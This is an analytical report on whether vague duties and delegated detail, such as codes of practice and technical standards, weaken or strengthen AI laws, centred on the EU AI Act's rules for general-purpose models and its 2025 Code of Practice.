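# Vague standards and delegated detail in AI laws

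## How a law can keep its clauses and lose force

AI laws require companies that build AI models to test and document them and to report accidents. Lawmakers can write out such a duty in full, or they can leave part of its content for a court, an agency, a standards body or a group of experts to supply after the law passes. This report calls the second approach *deferral*. The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on deferral for the most capable models. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, also relied on it, through a duty to take "reasonable care".

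Critics of deferral worry about *dilution*, a loss in what a law actually requires of the companies it covers. Dilution is easy to spot when a legislature strikes out a clause, but much harder when every clause survives and the wording has only softened or now refers to a document that nobody has written yet. Someone who compares two versions of such a bill heading by heading will find nothing missing. Whether the law has lost anything depends on what the later text contains and whether anyone can enforce it.

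### Precise and open-ended duties

A *precise duty* states in advance what a company must do and by when. An *open-ended duty* names a general quality of conduct, such as "reasonable" or "adequate", and what that requires is decided later. Lawyers call a precise duty a rule and an open-ended duty a standard. In this field, a standard in the legal sense is easy to confuse with a *technical standard*, which is a document published by an engineering body.

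The usual reference is *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow, which distinguishes the two by when their content is set. A rule's content is set before people act, and a standard's only afterwards. A speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unsafe speed is a standard, and a driver may learn exactly what it prohibits only from the judge.

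Kaplow's encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) separates how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour from when it supplies that detail. A speed limit is a crude rule because it ignores rain and traffic, whereas a judge who later decides whether someone's driving was "unsafe" can consider both. An open-ended duty may therefore end up with more detailed content than a precise one, so vague wording does not by itself mean that the law requires little.

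AI laws often use an arrangement that fits awkwardly into Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards. A code of practice or a technical standard may fill in the law's details after the legislature has voted but before a company releases its model, so the company can follow them much as it would a rule.

### One duty, written three ways

Complaints that lawmakers have watered down an AI bill tend to conflate two changes. Lawmakers can make the wording vaguer, so that "within 72 hours" becomes "promptly", or they can move the decision to someone else, so that it becomes "within the period that the regulator sets". Moving the decision need not make the duty vague, because the duty ends up precise whether the regulator chooses 24 hours, 72 hours or 30 days. Vague wording, however, always hands a decision to somebody, because someone has to settle what "promptly" means. If the law names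 nobody, the company decides first, and a judge decides later if a case comes to court.

An invented duty makes the difference easier to see. Suppose a bill starts out with this clause:

> Before releasing a model, the developer shall test whether it can help a person make a chemical weapon. The developer shall report any failed test to the regulator within 72 hours.

If a developer learns on Monday morning that its model has failed the test but doesn't write to the regulator until Friday morning, 96 hours later, it has broken the law. Nobody needs an expert witness to establish this. A developer that never ran the test has also broken the law, even if its model turns out to be harmless.

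The clause still has weaknesses. It does not define "test", so a developer could comply by asking the model ten easy questions. It also covers only chemical weapons, so a developer has no duty to check whether its model can help intruders break into a power station. Kaplow discusses this as the over- and underinclusiveness of rules, meaning that rules whose content is fixed in advance catch some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct.

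Now suppose that lawmakers amend the clause:

> The developer shall take reasonable care to test its model for dangerous capabilities before release, and to report failures to the regulator.

The law still requires testing and reporting, but its text no longer mentions the chemical weapon or the 72 hours. A court might still hold that any careful developer would have run a chemical-weapons test, and that waiting four days, until Friday, was careless. It might equally hold that four days was quick because other developers were taking a month to report. The duty is also broader in one respect, since it now covers the power station. But the regulator can no longer tell on Friday, from the text alone, that the developer is in breach.

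Lawmakers could instead have sent the detail elsewhere:

> The developer shall assess and reduce serious risks before release, and shall report serious failures without undue delay. A developer may show compliance by following a code of practice.

The law's effect now depends almost entirely on the code. If its drafters include chemical weapons and a 72-hour deadline, a developer that follows it does what the original clause required. If they set a 48-hour deadline and add four more dangers, with instructions for testing each, the developer does more. They might also write "in line with the developer's own procedures", which would pass the decision from the drafters to the company, after the legislature had already passed it to the drafters. The word "may" also allows a developer that dislikes the 72-hour deadline to decline the code and argue that its Friday letter satisfied the statute.

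### Who may fill the gap

Various parties, from judges to the regulated company itself, can fill in the details a law leaves out. What they write differs in legal weight and in how easily it can be changed.

| Text | Author | Binding force | Ease of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgment | Judges | Binds the parties and guides later cases | Hard: takes a new case or a new law |
| Agency regulation | A regulator, under a power in the statute | Binding | Moderate: usually takes a public consultation |
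| Implementing act (EU) | The European Commission, with a committee of member states | Binding | Moderate: takes the same procedure again |
| Harmonised standard (EU) | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity | Hard: often takes years |
| Code of practice (AI Act) | Experts and stakeholders, with the Commission's help | Voluntary, without that presumption | Fairly easy: takes a new round of drafting |
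| Guidelines | The regulator | Not binding; explain how the regulator reads the law | Easy |
| Safety policy | The company | None, unless a law, code or contract gives it some | Easiest |

A *presumption of conformity* is a legal assumption that a company following a given text meets the law, unless the authority shows otherwise. Under the AI Act, a developer gets this presumption by following a harmonised standard but not by following a code. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53* lets a developer rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. Following the standard then brings the presumption only for the duties it covers. A developer may follow neither, but it is still bound by the duty and must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

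In the table, instruments with less legal force are not always more flexible. Harmonised standards, for example, are voluntary but slow. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed a separate set of rules for "high-risk" AI systems, partly because the technical standards for them were late. A code's drafters can add a newly discovered danger without waiting for a parliament, but they can drop an expensive measure just as easily.

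Guidelines are near the bottom of the table, but they can matter a good deal because they often address who has to obey the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose models, they help to identify who counts as a model's provider when several companies develop it together, and they explain what counts as placing a model on the market. Offering it through an online interface counts, and so can using it internally for a process essential to a service that the company sells. A company that disagrees with that reading would have to persuade a court.

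When a legislature leaves a decision to the drafters of a code, they may pass part of it on to the companies being regulated. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (*the Code*), which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, a developer of the most capable models writes its own Safety and Security Framework. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the framework's contents, which include the developer's criteria for deciding that a risk is acceptable. The criteria must include measurable tiers of risk, and the developer must justify them and give the regulator an unredacted copy of the framework. On copyright, the courts make the final decision, so a company can follow the Code's copyright chapter and still lose a case over what the underlying law means.

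### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act covers many uses of AI, from hiring software to medical devices. One chapter deals with *general-purpose AI models*, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT. The legal definition, shown alongside *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

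Within this group the Act singles out *models with systemic risk*, its category for the most capable ones. A model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the law presumes high-impact capabilities once the computing used to train the model exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic). A provider over that threshold can contest the result by demonstrating that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk. So although the threshold is about as precise as a legal test can be, whether a model above it stays in the category depends on judgement.

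Three articles do most of the work.

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models carry systemic risk. The duty to publish a summary combines vague wording with delegation. The summary must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, so the office decides most of what "sufficiently" means when it designs the template. For the documentation, lawmakers listed the minimum contents in two annexes but let the Commission amend those lists as the technology develops.

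Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, who must evaluate the models, reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. It relies on terms such as "adequate" and "without undue delay", and its few words have to cover large subjects. The Commission's list of what providers must address, reported in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), includes cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

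Article 56 provides for codes of practice that can fill in those words. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of *Article 56*, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the codes and may invite providers and national authorities to help draft them. Civil society groups, academics and other companies may support the work. A code should contain commitments or measures and, where appropriate, performance indicators. The Commission must assess whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate.

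Lawmakers also allowed the Commission to set common rules itself, through a binding measure called an implementing act, if a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. That power remains, but the July 2026 amendment removed the Commission's separate power to approve a code and give it "general validity" across the Union, on the ground that codes have only "limited legal effect".

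The rules took effect in stages. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and Article 56 set 2 May 2025 as the deadline for codes of practice. The drafters missed it by about ten weeks. *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (Freshfields, 2025) dates the final Code to 10 July 2025, after drafts in November, December and March. Companies then had 23 days with the finished text before the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers of models on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

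The duties were law for the first year, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

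How strong the rules look therefore depends on when one examines them. In August 2024 a developer reading Article 55 would have found open-ended terms and a reference to a code that did not yet exist. A year later the code existed, but the Commission could not yet act on a breach. By the autumn of 2026 the Commission could fine developers, although the article's main duties had not changed since 2024. Lawmakers arguably gave up strength at the start, because they accepted the risk that the later text would be weak or would never come, but one could also say that they had postponed deciding how strong the duties would be.

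## The case that deferring detail weakens AI rules

Critics of deferral expect the later text to be weaker than what it replaced, even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose the legislature passes the version of the invented bill that leaves testing to a code of practice. The vote is on the evening news, but no reporter comes a year later when a working group meets to write the chapter on testing. A developer sends three lawyers and the engineer who runs its tests, while a consumer group sends one person, who also handles food labelling. The engineer says that a proper chemical-weapons test takes six months. Nobody else there has run one, so the group settles on "appropriate testing". The minister who sponsored the bill still calls it a tough law and refers complaints about the wording to the working group. Meanwhile, another developer has released a model after asking it ten easy questions,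 and the regulator can't find any provision that the developer broke.

The argument behind this story has four premises:

1. The public pays less attention to the later stages than to a vote in parliament.
2. The regulated companies have more staff, information and access there than anyone else.
3. Legislators can take credit for the law and avoid blame for what it ends up requiring.
4. Until the detail exists, nobody can show that a company has broken it.

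If all of this is true, one should expect a weaker text. But the premises come from different bodies of research, and some have much better support than others.

### Attention after the vote

The usual explanation of why inattention matters comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). When a policy costs each voter a little and gives an industry a lot, voters have little reason to find out about it, while the industry has good reason to campaign for it. His examples included the American quota on imported oil, which by his figures raised the country's fuel bill by at least $5 billion a year. He thought an informed public would have voted it down. He concluded that industries usually obtain the regulation they live under, and that it mostly benefits them. People now call this regulatory capture, though the phrase doesn't appear in Stigler's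 article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

Stigler's theory supports the critics of deferral less than they might hope, because his inattentive voter doesn't follow the legislature either. Precise rules can also serve an industry. According to Stigler, in the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a load of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. The political scientists Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, make the same point with the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930, in which Congress enacted exact figures that the industries concerned had largely worked out themselves.

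So the critics' argument also depends on attention dropping when drafting moves out of parliament. Lavertu (2013) offers some indirect evidence. Among significant American statutes enacted between 1947 and 1992, those on subjects that usually attract little public attention contained, by one measure, 48% more provisions delegating decisions to the executive. This fits the idea that legislators write out the detail when voters are watching, but the pattern could also arise because technical subjects both bore the public and need specialists. The study compares different subjects, so it doesn't show how far attention to a single law falls after it passes.

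In Europe the claim looks stronger for technical standards than for the Code. Few people follow a standards committee, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over the harmonised standards that the Commission requests. The Code drew more attention, though still much less than a vote on the Act itself. About a thousand people and organisations took part in drafting it, and members of the European Parliament set up a special committee to follow how the Commission implements the Act.

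### Who has the staff and the information

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) is the best-known statement of this worry about the AI Act, and it predates the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It studied the original proposal, which set broad requirements for high-risk systems and left the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the technical standards. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that companies would follow these voluntary standards because doing so is cheaper and safer than interpreting the law themselves, so standardisation was "arguably where the real rule-making" would occur. Consumer organisations struggle to take part because they lack money and the procedures are arcane. Most communities that an AI system might affect have no experience of standardisation. Setting the standards is also not purely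 technical, since somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Five years later, little had changed. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a study of how the Act handles AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, reports that most members of the responsible European committee come from industry. Academics and civil society groups may join, but few do, often because they lack the resources or don't know they can.

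Having the most participants in the drafting is an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee a weak text, partly because other businesses may want a strict one. Stigler found that states with a lot of livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later. He attributed this to farmers, a well-defined group of customers with a reason to resist licensing. Companies that build products on someone else's AI model are in a somewhat similar position. They need good documentation from the model's provider, and the Act lets them complain to the AI Office if they suspect an infringement.

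Large companies may also prefer expensive rules. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts the economist Sam Peltzman's more cautious version of Stigler's thesis. American drug-approval rules may do good on balance, but established firms can bear their cost far more easily than small innovators, and many small banks closed after the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010. An industry can therefore have great influence over a demanding rule. But the first criticism in an appreciative anniversary essay in ProMarket is that Stigler "overclaims" when he says that industries generally acquire regulation.

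The most direct answer to the staffing worry is to put someone from outside the industry in charge of drafting. If an independent scientist who has run chemical-weapons tests chairs the hypothetical working group, the chair can check the engineer's claim about six months. The Commission did something like this for the Code, appointing 13 scientists to lead its working groups. This is only a partial answer because, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, the Act still gives model providers the leading role. But the number of industry lawyers involved does not by itself show that the Code is weak.

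### The threat not to sign

Companies could also influence the Code through their decision whether to sign it, and this would have worked even with the most independent chair. Ten days before the final text came out, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that some people in the EU had made large companies' signatures "the currency of the Code's success", wanting to look friendly to innovation and to calm relations with Washington. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, a policy organisation. Once officials judge the Code by its signatures, a company can ask for something in return for signing, and officials who fear that no one will sign have a reason to soften what the experts write.

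Nemitz and Oueslati also accused the Commission of giving a few American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest draft. They named no clause that had become weaker as a result, so their article is evidence about pressure, but we need to compare the drafts to tell whether the pressure worked. They cited Meta as a sign that companies' decisions to sign had little to do with the Code's substance, because Meta had announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign.

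Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission had more leverage against such a threat than it was using. Companies that don't sign the Code must still comply with the Act by other means, which takes more effort than following the Code. Nemitz and Oueslati also expected American judges to treat a refusal to follow the Code as a lack of reasonable care, though they cited no case in which a judge had done so. They noted that the Commission could adopt the Code, perhaps in a stricter version, even if no company signed it.

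That last option has since narrowed, because the July 2026 amendment left the Commission only an implementing act, which is slower. A threat not to sign will therefore probably carry more weight in the next revision of the Code than it did in 2025.

When Gardhouse and colleagues wrote, 24 providers had signed the code and Meta had not. The number of signatories doesn't show whether officials softened the code for companies, because companies would also sign a demanding code if it were less burdensome than the alternative.

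### Credit for the law, blame for the detail

Legislators usually explain deferral by saying that the subject is complicated and time is short. In *Legislative choice of regulatory forms*, the political scientist Morris Fiorina (1982) considered such explanations "largely rationalizations". He argued that politicians find the time to deal with complexity when they have a reason to. One motive he collected in the paper's earlier version, *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms* (1981), is the wish to escape the burdens of regulating directly, including the political ones. By voting for "adequate" protection instead of a six-month test, a legislator offends nobody and avoids having to face the companies that would have to run the test.

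Fiorina was surveying possible answers and said he had reached no firm conclusion. Later experiments do support the psychology behind this answer. *Shifting the Blame* reports an experiment in which participants could choose between a fair and an unfair allocation or delegate the choice to someone else. It used punishments to measure whom people held responsible. Delegating did shift responsibility, and the prospect of shifting it was a powerful motive to delegate. Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, measured blame more directly and found that people could escape it even by delegating to an intermediary with no real power. But in politics, unlike in the laboratory, an opposition party can remind voters who delegated the decision.

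Lavertu's figures also fit the theory poorly, because he found that legislators delegate less on prominent subjects. Blame should worry them most when the public is watching, so one might expect them to delegate most on those subjects.

The AI Act has a plainer explanation. Gardhouse and colleagues write that general-purpose AI entered the negotiations late, which left the provisions on it underspecified, and that formal standardisation could not have supplied the missing detail before the duties began. Fiorina might have asked why lawmakers could not extend the timetable. Either way, we can infer little about the resulting text from the motive for delegating, because a minister who hands over a difficult decision out of cowardice may still hand it to people who make it well.

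A more important question is whether legislators stop caring once they have delegated. Epstein and O'Halloran say that most attacks on delegation assume this, among other things, and they reject the assumption. They argue that legislators rarely delegate without constraints and can supervise with little effort by waiting for affected groups to complain. The EU's lawmakers did attach constraints, such as the Commission's duty to assess the Code. But supervision by complaint is clearly biased towards companies, because they notice within days that a draft would cost them money, while the people put at risk by a missing chemical-weapons test will probably never hear of the draft.

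### Proving a breach before the detail exists

Critics often overstate the last premise. An open-ended duty binds from the day it applies, whether or not anyone has written the detail. A developer that ran no evaluation of its model with systemic risk would have breached Article 55 in August 2025 even if the Code had never appeared. The Commission could not have fined that developer for another year, but vague wording did not cause the delay.

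A general duty to test favors a developer that asks its model only ten easy questions. The developer has tested its model, and the regulator must show that the testing was inadequate without any text that defines adequate testing. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius observed that broad requirements like this are often unsuited to direct application, which is why companies rely so heavily on technical standards. If a regulator hesitates to enforce the AI Act, citizens can't step in by suing under the Act itself, because, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, it gives them no right to do so. A general duty also protects people only while it is in force, and the postponed duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force.

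Gardhouse and colleagues take the argument further, in what is probably its strongest current version. They argue that the difficulty can continue after the detail is published, because the detail may itself leave the decision to the company. Under the Code, providers choose measures that they consider "appropriate" or in line with the "state of the art", and must justify the choice. For AI agents, the Code lists possible safeguards, such as ways to identify an agent or monitor incidents, but does not oblige providers to adopt them. Similarly, the technical standards for high-risk systems offer metrics and advice on method for accuracy, but no figure that counts as accurate enough. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that this flexibility may help the rules adapt, but they expect it to produce divergent interpretations and make enforcement harder.

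Two points temper this argument. First, a provider that has to justify its choice must give the AI Office a reasoned document to dispute, and the developer with ten easy questions would find that document hard to write. Second, Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act gives little attention to malicious misuse, whereas the Code requires extensive measures against it. They object that the Code requires less than a text prescribing particular methods would, but it can still require much more than the Act alone. Oueslati also co-wrote the article on signatures, so the two works should not count as fully independent evidence.

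### What would count against the view

Judging whether the later text is weaker requires a baseline. Where a bill once contained a precise duty, a reader can compare the two. The AI Act's short provisions on general-purpose models offer no such easy baseline, and critics tend to compare the Code with an earlier draft of it or with the rules they would have liked. Nobody can observe the most important baseline, which is what parliament would have passed if it had been obliged to write the detail itself.

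It would count against the critics if a demanding measure that large providers had publicly opposed survived into the final text with its deadline or threshold intact. A single case could be luck, but regular cases would seriously undermine the theory, particularly if they involved the measures that cost companies most. It would also count against the critics if a regulator penalised a company for breaching the general duty before any code or technical standard had spelled it out.

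The critics also have to say beforehand whether they expect company influence to make a code laxer or stricter. If they treat a lax code as evidence of capture, and a strict one as evidence that big companies wanted to burden their smaller rivals, then no code could count against their theory. Those who think deferral weakens AI rules are committed to predicting a lax code, so a strict one should lower their confidence.

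## The case that deferring detail preserves or adds strength

A precise duty can become less effective even if nobody amends it. Suppose parliament writes the chemical-weapons test into the invented bill as a list of 200 questions that every model must refuse. Within a year, developers have trained their models to refuse all 200. But users can now get the same help by uploading a photograph of laboratory equipment and asking what to do next, which no model allowed when parliament wrote the list. The developers have obeyed the law, and the regulator can't object until parliament votes again. If the bill had required "adequate testing", the regulator could have objected as soon as it learned of the gap.

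### When it pays to write the detail first

Kaplow gives the general form of this argument by comparing the costs of rules and standards. Someone has to work out what either kind of law requires. Lawmakers who write a precise duty do that work once, before anyone acts, so a precise duty usually costs more to write than an open-ended one. But under an open-ended duty, each company has to pay advisers to interpret it, and a regulator or court has to interpret it again in every case.

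Whether the early work pays depends on how often people use the result. Call the extra cost of writing the precise duty F, the saving each time someone applies it s, and the number of times people apply it before it goes out of date n. The precise duty is cheaper if

n × s > F

Millions of drivers use a speed limit, so even an expensive study of the right limit would pay for itself. A rule for frontier AI would apply to far fewer people. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the scientists who chaired its drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have the Code's safety duties. Suppose that ten developers each release two models a year, that a good statutory test costs €3 million more to devise than the word "adequate", and that each use of it saves €100,000 in fees. The test pays for itself after 30 uses. Developers would use it 20 times a year, so it would produce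 a net loss of €1 million if it went out of date after one year and a net gain of €3 million if it lasted three.

So the case for open-ended duties depends on methods changing quickly and on there being few companies, and the number of companies may not stay small. The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. With 200 releases a year, the invented test would break even in about eight weeks. The threshold is also an example of a precise provision that becomes outdated. The chairs thought it might have been appropriate when the Act passed but would soon fail to single out the most advanced models. They urged the Commission to update it, which the Commission can do because lawmakers deferred part of that decision.

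Kaplow's reasoning can also support deferring one part of a duty but not another. Testing methods go out of date quickly, so defenders of deferral have good grounds for leaving them unspecified. They have hardly any for preferring "without undue delay" to a 72-hour reporting deadline, which takes almost no effort to write and will make as much sense in ten years as it does now.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a law if they can find out cheaply beforehand what it requires. A large AI developer can afford good lawyers, but if no court has heard a similar case, those lawyers can only guess what a court will call "adequate". A judgment that explains the duty afterwards comes too late if the harm can't be undone. The calculation also compares only the cost of two ways of writing a law, so it doesn't address the concern that industry will persuade the later drafters to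 weaken the text.

A code of practice eases this timing problem if its drafters keep it up to date. The chairs recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases and guidance from the AI Office in between. Two years is a long time in AI. In July 2025 the chairs gave o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models, and newer models have since overtaken all three.

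The Code therefore also uses wording whose meaning changes as methods improve. According to its recitals (the introductory clauses that guide how to read it), appropriate measures will often mean at least "the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The list of 200 questions would then stop being good enough once better tests existed. But the standard won't rise if every developer settles for easy questions and nobody develops better tests.

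### Delegating to people who know more

Parliament may also lack the knowledge to write a good test, however hard it tries. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), Epstein and O'Halloran compare a legislature to a firm deciding whether to make something itself or buy it. Writing the detail takes legislators' time, and they may get it wrong or compromise it in bargains with one another. If they delegate, officials may pursue their own aims. Epstein and O'Halloran assume that legislators mainly want to be re-elected, and predict that they will choose whichever option serves that aim better. Congress writes tax law in great detail because the detail lets it give tax breaks to particular industries. It readily delegates airline safety, which needs technical experts and wins few votes because voters rarely credit politicians for preventing crashes.

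Epstein and O'Halloran tested their theory on 257 major American laws passed between 1947 and 1992. For each law, they calculated the share of its main provisions that delegated a decision to the executive, then reduced it for procedural limits such as reporting requirements and rights of appeal. Laws on more complex subjects left the executive more discretion on all three measures of complexity they used. The average score was only 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, so Congress rarely handed over a whole subject. Two of the complexity measures relied on how many hearings the responsible committee held, which may reflect controversy as much as technical difficulty. More importantly, the study measures how much legislators delegate, not how well the resulting rules work.

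The book offers one example of a good result, the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required industries to use the "best available control technology" and left the Environmental Protection Agency to decide what "best" meant. Epstein and O'Halloran credit this choice with making tough environmental standards possible. "Best" is about as vague as "adequate", but it sets a higher standard, because a company can't defend a mediocre filter by arguing that it is good enough. The agency could also bind companies, which the drafters of the Code could not.

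AI testing needs experts, as airline safety does, but it is much harder to supervise. Epstein and O'Halloran point out that aviation failures are spectacular and well publicised, which makes delegated power easy to monitor. But a poor test of an AI model's chemical-weapons risks might go unnoticed outside the company. Epstein and O'Halloran don't expect perfect supervision even in the fields that legislators do delegate, because legislators who lacked the time and expertise to write the rules "will not magically find these resources" when they have to oversee someone else's rules.

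Delegation also brings in expertise only if the body that receives the task has experts. The Code's chairs praised the AI Office's staff but thought there were far too few of them. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people, and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. The chairs wrote that the staff had so many urgent deadlines that following developments at the frontier was "nobody's job". They cited Britain's AI Security Institute as a model because it seeks out leading researchers and pays them far more than governments usually do. The Commission had brought in outside scientists to draft the Code, but the AI Office's staff have to apply it.

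### Getting a law passed at all

The precise law that critics of deferral compare with a vague one might never have passed. Epstein and O'Halloran illustrate this with the closing of American military bases. From 1976 Congress required a full environmental study before any closure, and for twelve years no base closed. Members found it very hard to vote for closing a particular base. When a committee proposed in 1990 to close the naval base on Staten Island, the local representative warned colleagues that their bases could be next and got the proposal gutted.

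In 1988 Congress let an independent commission decide which military bases to close. The commission listed 86, and neither the defence secretary nor Congress could amend the list. Once the secretary had accepted it, it would take effect unless Congress rejected the whole list within 45 working days. The House voted overwhelmingly to let it stand. The closures from this and three later rounds saved an estimated $5.6 billion a year. Members avoided a difficult vote, much as Fiorina would have predicted, and the result was tougher than anything they had managed to pass themselves.

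The EU's Code lacked the features that protected the list of base closures. Companies could press for changes to every draft and then decide whether to sign, whereas members of Congress could only accept or reject the whole list. Even the base closures included a concession, a requirement that the savings from each closure cover its cost within six years. This requirement spared some of the bases in the worst condition, including one where unexploded Civil War shells made the clean-up too expensive.

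A vague clause can also win votes because each side hopes its own reading will prevail. Law & Liberty's *Originalism and the Incentives of the Legislator* calls this "probabilistic logrolling" and points out that it can work even if each side thinks it will probably lose. Suppose a bill needs the votes of two factions, one wanting strict tests and the other light ones. Each values its own version at 10, no law at 0 and the other side's version at −4, so neither precise version can pass. If the bill instead requires "adequate" tests, and each faction thinks it has a 40% chance of getting its own reading, each expects 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6. That is better than no law, so both vote for the bill.

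This produces a law where precise wording would have produced none. But the strict faction is taking a gamble it expects to lose, and losing would leave it worse off than having no law, perhaps because a weak law makes it harder to pass a strong one later. Vague wording also doesn't always win enough support. SB 1047 required only "reasonable care", and the governor of California still vetoed it. We can't know whether the AI Act would have passed with precise duties for general-purpose models.

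### What supporters of the Code claim for it

The chairs of the Code's safety chapter called it "the best framework of its kind in the world" and hoped it would become a starting point for global standards. They were judging their own work, but they acknowledged difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They described the Code as one part of a wider system, whose success depended on regular updates, more staff and a whistleblower channel at the AI Office. They also said they had written the chapter for a handful of companies. If the law comes to cover hundreds of models, the Commission may have to apply the chapter less strictly or narrow its scope.

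In *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, Caroli and Uuk (2025) defended the timetable a few hours before the Commission published the Code. Laura Caroli had advised a member of the European Parliament on AI policy, and Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that took part in the drafting. They were replying to two open letters, one from 46 chief executives of European companies who asked for a two-year pause, and one from 33 founders and investors who objected that "companies cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form". Caroli and Uuk answered that the rules were already in Articles 53 and 55, that companies had known the starting date for about a year, and that the Code would merely help them comply.

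They were right that the duties didn't depend on the Code, but the Act sets out those duties less clearly than they claimed. The founders and investors had a point about the lack of clarity, though it was a better reason to finish the Code than to suspend the law.

Caroli and Uuk thought that the drafters had already weakened the Code substantially, and they noted that model providers had attended workshops closed to civil society. They also reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched the industry's best practices. If so, the Code may have required little new from the most careful companies. It could still add strength, because less careful companies would have to catch up, and signatories could no longer abandon a practice quietly, as they could when it was voluntary, without having to answer to the AI Office.

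Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) credits the Code with clarifying the Act's obligations and giving future lawmakers a "playbook" for making decisions about AI democratically. Clear obligations help a regulator prove a breach, but they can still be undemanding. Chatham House also observes that companies complain about European rules and then mostly comply. Google, for example, agreed to sign the Code while warning that it could slow AI development in Europe.

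### The complaint that the Code goes too far

Some of the Code's fiercest opponents object to it because they agree with its supporters that a delegated text can add strength. Heiber and Torres (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued that the first draft "goes beyond the EU AI Act", citing, for example, requirements to publish extensively and to accept testing by the AI Office and by outside parties whom the draft did not define. They feared that companies would have to reveal trade secrets and that the AI Office could not keep such sensitive material safe. Leaked details could help someone misuse a powerful model, so the concern is about safety as well as profit.

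In 2025 the US government sent the Commission a démarche, a formal diplomatic protest. According to MLex's *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice*, the government asked for a pause in implementing the AI Act, or at least for fixes to flaws in the Code. Meta refused to sign the Code. Chatham House reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code's "over-reach" would "throttle" the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe.

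The democratic objection is serious, because code drafters who add a duty that parliament never approved have made law without a vote. Critics who fear dilution also dislike decisions made outside parliament, though they expect the drafters to demand too little. The drafters could reply that "adequate" must require something in practice, and that a careful company would test its models roughly as the Code describes. Even if the Chamber is right that a measure appears nowhere in the Act's text, the Act's general duty could already have required it.

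The complaint is weaker evidence of a demanding code than it seems, because companies have a reason to complain about almost any draft while they can still change it. The Chamber published its objections in December 2024, when two more drafts and the final text were still to come. To use invented figures, suppose that industry groups would call a demanding code excessive 95% of the time and a weak one 80% of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely should respond to the complaint by raising the chance that the code is demanding from 50% to only about 54%. The Chamber's specific examples are more useful than its general verdict, because one can check whether those measures stayed in the final text.

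Meta had already objected to the earlier drafts, so its refusal to sign may have had little to do with the final wording, although the refusal looks like better evidence because it continued even when the company could no longer change the text. Meta also doesn't refuse every code. In August 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) reported that Meta had accepted a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. About two months later, Meta and five other companies made commitments to the White House on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes these commitments as part of a self-regulatory approach.

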